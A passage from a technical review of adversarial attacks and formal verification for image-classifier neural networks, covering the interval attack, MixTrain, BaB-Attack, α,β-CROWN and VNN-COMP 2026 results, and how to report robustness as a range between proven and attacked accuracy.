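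Training with PGD soon reached an estimated robust accuracy of 89.3%. Training with the interval attack had not converged as well after 12 hours. It took about 15.5 hours to reach 80%, 47 times as long as PGD training needed, so PGD took about 20 minutes.

In their 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the uneven distribution of the losses that the attack finds, which would make training unstable. In 2019 they attributed it to the amount of computation the bounds require. Faster hardware or bounds that need less computation would help if computation is the main problem, but would help much less if the training signal is too uneven. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

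The result shows that training on interval attacks was too slow to be practical in 2019, but not whether it would have produced a more robust network. The 2018 paper measures estimated robust accuracy with PGD, which favors a network trained on PGD, and neither paper reports how well the network trained on interval attacks resists the interval attack.

### MixTrain and the case for provable training

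Wang and colleagues concluded that researchers should put less effort into improving adversarial training and more into verifiably robust training, which minimizes a provable bound on the loss. A proof of safety also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

The main obstacle was cost. According to the 2018 paper, the best existing method was hundreds of times slower than ordinary training, and it also lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. MixTrain addresses both problems. To save time, it computes bounds for only a random sample of the training images, as few as one in each batch of 50. To protect accuracy, it minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

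L = (1 − α) · (ordinary loss) + α · (worst-case loss from the bounds)

After each pass through the data, MixTrain raises α by 0.05 if accuracy is above a chosen target and lowers it by 0.05 otherwise. A small CIFAR-10 network trained this way had a verified robust accuracy of 37.6%, compared with 30.9% when α stayed at 0.5. Verified robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and that the bounds prove safe.

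On the small MNIST network at ε = 0.3, MixTrain and PGD training compare as follows:

| Training | Time | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32 min | 98.8% | 89.3% | 0% |
| MixTrain | 14 min | 95.4% | 87.3% | 52.0% |

MixTrain lost 3.4 points of ordinary accuracy and 2 points of accuracy under PGD, but the bounds could prove about half of the images safe. The bounds were too loose to prove anything about the network trained with PGD, so its zero doesn't mean that every image has an adversarial example.

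Wang and colleagues then attacked five networks trained with MixTrain. The budget was again 0.3 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.0348 on rescaled inputs, or about 2 of the 255 color levels. The middle columns show accuracy under each attack.

| Network | PGD | CW | Interval attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, large | 89.4% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 58.4% |
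| CIFAR-10, small | 54.6% | 53.9% | 53.1% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 63.5% | 62.8% | 62.2% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 61.0% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 35.2% |

The interval attack was still the strongest of the three on every network, but it lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points more than PGD. It found 3% to 8% more violations than PGD, compared with 29% and 43% more on the fully connected networks.

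Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that MixTrain makes networks more reliable against unknown attacks. That is plausible, because training that tightens the bounds should leave fewer hidden maxima for the attack to find with interval gradients. But the networks compared differ in architecture as well as training method. Those on which the interval attack had a large advantage were fully connected, while all five MixTrain networks are convolutional. The interval attack also led restarted PGD by only 1.2 points on Mądry's convolutional network, which was trained with ordinary PGD. A fair test would compare the interval attack's lead on two networks with the same architecture, one trained with PGD and the other with MixTrain.

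The case for provable training depends more on how many images the bounds can prove safe than on this result, since a proof holds however weak the known attacks are. In 2018 that number was still low. Twelve hours of training raised the small MNIST network's verified robust accuracy only to 60.1%. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, a dataset of photographs, MixTrain reached 19.4% against much smaller perturbations, and ordinary accuracy was 26.2%, compared with 36.2% from regular training.

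For 15 to 35% of the test images, depending on the network, nobody had either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed. These images account for the gap between the verified accuracy and the accuracy under the interval attack. Better attacks could lower the accuracy under attack, and tighter bounds could raise the verified accuracy. For the small MNIST network in the table, the experiments establish only that true robust accuracy lies between 52.0% and 86.7%.

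## How later attacks and verifiers tested the idea, 2019 to 2026

### The MNIST challenge after February 2019

The interval attack probably held first place in the MNIST challenge for six months. Madry and colleagues kept the leaderboard open until May 2022, and these are the white-box entries that beat it:

| Attack | Date | Accuracy | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval attack | February 2019 | 88.42% | 1,158 |
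| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% | 1,164 |
| Quantized gradients | October 2019 | 88.32% | 1,168 |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% | 1,175 |
| PGD with output diversified initialization | February 2020 | 88.13% | 1,187 |
| Adaptive distributionally adversarial attack | uncertain | 88.06% | 1,194 |
| PCROS Attack | October 2020 | 88.04% | 1,196 |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% | 1,200 |

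In two and a half years, researchers found adversarial examples for only 42 more of the 10,000 images. Either the attacks had come close to measuring the network's true robust accuracy, or they had all missed the same images. We can't tell which from the leaderboard, because it contains no proofs.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, which targets each of the nine wrong classes separately. An ordinary attack usually pushes toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, but that class may be unable to outscore the correct one anywhere within the perturbation budget. The interval attack's script uses bounds to pick a wrong class, but trying all nine makes that choice unnecessary.

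If the network is linear over the allowed region, MultiTargeted always finds the best perturbation in nine restarts. Mądry's MNIST network is far from linear, and MultiTargeted alone lowered its accuracy only to 88.43%, fooling it on one fewer image than the interval attack did. The leaderboard entry alternated MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD.

PGD with ordinary gradients did better than either. Gowal and colleagues tuned its optimizer, loss and step sizes, then ran 1,000 steps from each of 1,800 starts. This lowered accuracy to 88.21% and fooled the network on 21 more images than the interval attack had.

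That result weakens the case that attacking this network required interval gradients, but PGD may have used far more computation than the interval attack. With its default settings, the interval attack's script takes at most about 21,000 gradient steps and 54 interval steps per image. Even if each interval step took as long as 2,100 gradient steps, the highest ratio Wang and colleagues measured, the total would equal about 134,000 gradient steps, while tuned PGD could take 1.8 million. This comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues measured other networks and the settings behind the leaderboard entry are unknown.

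*Square Attack* (2019) describes an attack that uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, so the zero gradients caused by the network's first layer can't affect its search.

Like the interval attack, output diversified initialization, from *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020), chooses where PGD starts. Random starts that are far apart in pixel space can still give similar outputs, so the method first takes two gradient steps that push the class scores in a random direction, then runs PGD. It fooled the network on 29 more images than the interval attack, and the two extra steps add almost no computation, so it looks like the more practical way to choose starting points on this network.

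No independent replication of the interval attack appears to have been published. The challenge organizers checked Wang's submitted images but not the method. Gowal and colleagues compared their results with the leaderboard figure and did not rerun the attack. They didn't report which images each attack broke, so the interval attack may have succeeded on some images where tuned PGD failed. The larger gains on the two fully connected networks and the experiment with 100,000 starts remain unchecked.

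### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A leaderboard for one network can't measure how well new defenses work, and results from PGD depend heavily on its settings. Gowal and colleagues found that the usual fixed settings were suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year. A defender who uses weak settings will overestimate robustness.

In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that need no tuning and use no verification bounds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest misclassified point, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

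RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched the same year, ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It can also record a lower accuracy when someone finds a stronger attack on a particular defense. AutoAttack remains the usual test for image classifiers that are too large to verify.

### BaB-Attack: searching over ReLUs

Wang and Jana returned to attacks guided by bounds in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The paper introduced BaB-Attack, which searches over on/off patterns of the ReLUs instead of moving through pixel space. Once every ReLU is fixed on or off, the network is linear, and a linear solver can find the worst input that fits that pattern. There are usually far too many patterns to try them all, so the attack has to choose among them.

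It uses branch and bound, which repeatedly splits a problem into smaller ones and uses bounds to rule some of them out. Fixing a few ReLUs defines a region of inputs. For each region, a verifier called α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin, the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score. If the bound is positive, no input in the region can be misclassified as that wrong class, so the region is ruled out for that class.

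The search has four parts:

1. **Beam search.** The attack splits on eight ReLUs at a time, which turns each region into 256 smaller ones. It keeps a random sample, with a preference for very negative bounds. A region with a bound of −20 is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn first as one with −10.
2. **Exact solving.** A mixed-integer solver searches the most promising regions. This is much easier than solving the whole problem, because many ReLUs are already fixed.
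3. **Diving.** PGD supplies a pool of near misses, inputs that the network almost misclassifies. The attack fixes the ReLUs on which all of them agree, which makes the solver's problem smaller still.
4. **Local search.** Starting from one near miss, the solver may change only the ReLUs on which the near misses disagree.

The beam search goes deep into a few branches because an attack needs only one adversarial example. A verifier has to settle every region and usually works on the one with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow search.

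Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on images that had resisted much stronger attacks than those of 2019. They ran AutoAttack and two improved versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, on all 10,000 test images. They then removed every image that a verifier could prove safe. On the remaining images, they compared BaB-Attack with Gurobi, a general-purpose mixed-integer solver, allowing one hour per image.

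| Network | Hard images | Solver found | BaB-Attack found | Average time, solver | Average time, BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST model A | 47 | 20 | 20 | 66 s | 36 s |
| MNIST model B | 616 | 20 | 32 | 2,210 s | 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 model E | 914 | 3 | 6 | 1,852 s | 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 model F | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 938 s | 66 s |

Model A is a smaller version of Mądry's MNIST network without the pooling layers. The average times exclude images on which an attack timed out.

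These images show that strong input-space attacks still miss some adversarial examples, though few of those now known. The earlier attacks had broken 1,576 images on model A and 2,271 on model B, so BaB-Attack raised the totals by 1.3% and 1.4%. Wang and colleagues reported a 47% gain in 2019, but over a much weaker baseline.

BaB-Attack is also slow, often taking minutes where gradient attacks take seconds. It needs the network's weights, works on ReLU networks and depends on a verifier that can handle the network. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for images on which faster attacks have failed, but not for large vision models.

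### Did the bounds help?

Zhang and colleagues also ran BaB-Attack with some of its parts removed. This is the closest published test of whether bounds help an attack choose where to search. The table gives the number of images broken:

| Version of the search | Model A, out of 20 | Model B, out of 616 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of regions | 8 | 4 |
| Choice guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided, with diving | 16 | 10 |
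| Guided, with local search | 20 | 31 |
| All parts | 20 | 32 |

On model A, using bounds for guidance doubled the number of successes from 8 to 16. The test used only 20 images, apparently the ones that the full attack had broken, but an increase this large is unlikely to be chance. On model B, the increase from 4 to 6 is too small to mean much.

Most of the gain on model B came from local search, which starts from PGD's near misses. Local search doesn't use the bounds to choose a region, but its solver does use bounds on each ReLU's input. Zhang and colleagues didn't test local search without the guided beam search, so it's unclear how much the two depend on each other.

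The test supports the general idea behind the interval attack more than its specific method, because BaB-Attack uses the value of a bound to choose a region, while the interval attack uses the slope of the bounds to choose a direction. Zhang and colleagues cite the interval attack but don't include it in their comparisons, although Wang was a lead author of both papers. Running the interval attack on the 47 and 616 hard images would have shown whether interval gradients find anything that modern input-space attacks miss.

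*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provided a second test. Its verifier, ABONN, scores each unresolved region by combining how negative its bound is with how many ReLUs are already fixed. It usually explores the highest-scoring regions first, but sometimes tries neglected ones in case the scores are misleading. The main baseline used the same bounds and rule for choosing ReLUs, but explored regions in the order they were created.

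On three CIFAR-10 networks, ABONN solved 248 of 336 problems within 1,000 seconds each, while the baseline solved 76. On two MNIST networks, ABONN solved 149 of 216 and the baseline solved 154. Bounds therefore helped a great deal, but only on the larger CIFAR-10 networks. These totals include both proofs and adversarial examples. Fukuda and colleagues also report large time savings on problems where an adversarial example exists, which is where a better search order should help most.

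ABONN also solved far more of the CIFAR-10 problems than α,β-CROWN, but that comparison is less informative because the experiments ran on a machine without a graphics processor (GPU), and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from GPUs.

### How current verifiers combine attacks and bounds

α,β-CROWN, which Wang and Jana helped develop, uses linear bounds like Neurify's but doesn't fix their slopes in advance. For an undecided ReLU with input z, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The α part of the method adjusts this slope by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. The β part accounts for ReLUs that branch and bound has already fixed. According to Zhang and colleagues, BaB-Attack is now part of the tool.

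LeCates and Wu (2026) report in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that the α method underlies the top two tools in the two previous editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026. Vibecheck, which adjusts slopes in a similar way, came second. Two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

The results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) show what attacks and bounds each contribute. The main track had 3,373 problems, many of them outside image classification. A tool could solve a problem by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple ran PGD and then tried to prove the property with bounds, without branching.

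| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Attacks that need little computation are therefore enough for most of the violations that current tools can find, and more intensive search is needed mainly for proofs. PGD may be able to find an even larger share of the counterexamples, since SuperSimple had results on only 17 of the 24 benchmarks. But some benchmarks contain few counterexamples that PGD can find, because their designers removed them.

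The SoundnessBench benchmark tests whether verifiers wrongly declare a problem safe when it has a counterexample. Its designers planted the counterexamples to be hard for PGD to find. These cases are artificial, but they show why a failed attack can't be treated as proof that a problem is safe when checking a verifier.

Running the attack first also saves time, since finding an adversarial example makes a proof attempt unnecessary. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report in *Veriphi* that this cut the average time per MNIST image from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. The attack found adversarial examples for only 40% of the images, though, so skipping those proofs can't explain the whole saving. Their verified accuracies also look wrong. For one network, verified accuracy rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08, although any proof for the larger ε also holds for the smaller one.

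Researchers also use gradients to speed up proofs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses them to find how far each branch must be split before the verifier can settle it. This cut average verification time by 17% to 30% on five networks.

### Reporting robustness as a range

As with the MixTrain networks, attacks give an upper limit on robust accuracy and proofs give a lower one. The counts that Zhang and colleagues published are detailed enough to calculate both:

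| Network | ε | Lower limit (proofs) | Upper limit before BaB-Attack | Upper limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST model A | 0.3 | 81.71% | 82.18% | 81.98% |
| MNIST model B | 0.3 | 67.46% | 73.62% | 73.30% |
| CIFAR-10 model E | 2/255 | 44.35% | 53.49% | 53.43% |
| CIFAR-10 model F | 2/255 | 9.00% | 21.07% | 20.81% |
| CIFAR-10 model G | 2/255 | 50.15% | 50.15% | 50.15% |

For model A, the range is so narrow that either limit is a good estimate. For model F, the upper limit is more than twice the lower one. For model G, the two limits are equal, probably because its training minimized a provable bound, which made the model easy to verify. Model E would look more robust than model G from attack results alone, but the ranges don't show which is more robust.

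The same problem affects comparisons based only on proofs. Ladner and colleagues give results for two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The standard network has a verified robust accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images unresolved, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wider network has a verified robust accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% unresolved, so its true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network could therefore be more robust despite its lower verified accuracy.

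A lower limit also depends on the verifier being correct. LeCates and Wu note that their tool and other leading verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, so the guarantees ignore rounding errors. Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organizers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. An adversarial example is easier to check because anyone can run it through the network, although rounding can matter when it is very close to the decision boundary.

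A useful report would give the percentages of images proved safe, successfully attacked and unresolved, along with the attacks used, the number of restarts and the time limits. For large networks, the percentage proved safe may be zero or unknown. Other kinds of perturbation can also leave many images unresolved. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tight, scalable verification as an open challenge when the budget limits the total Euclidean size of a change instead of the change to each pixel.
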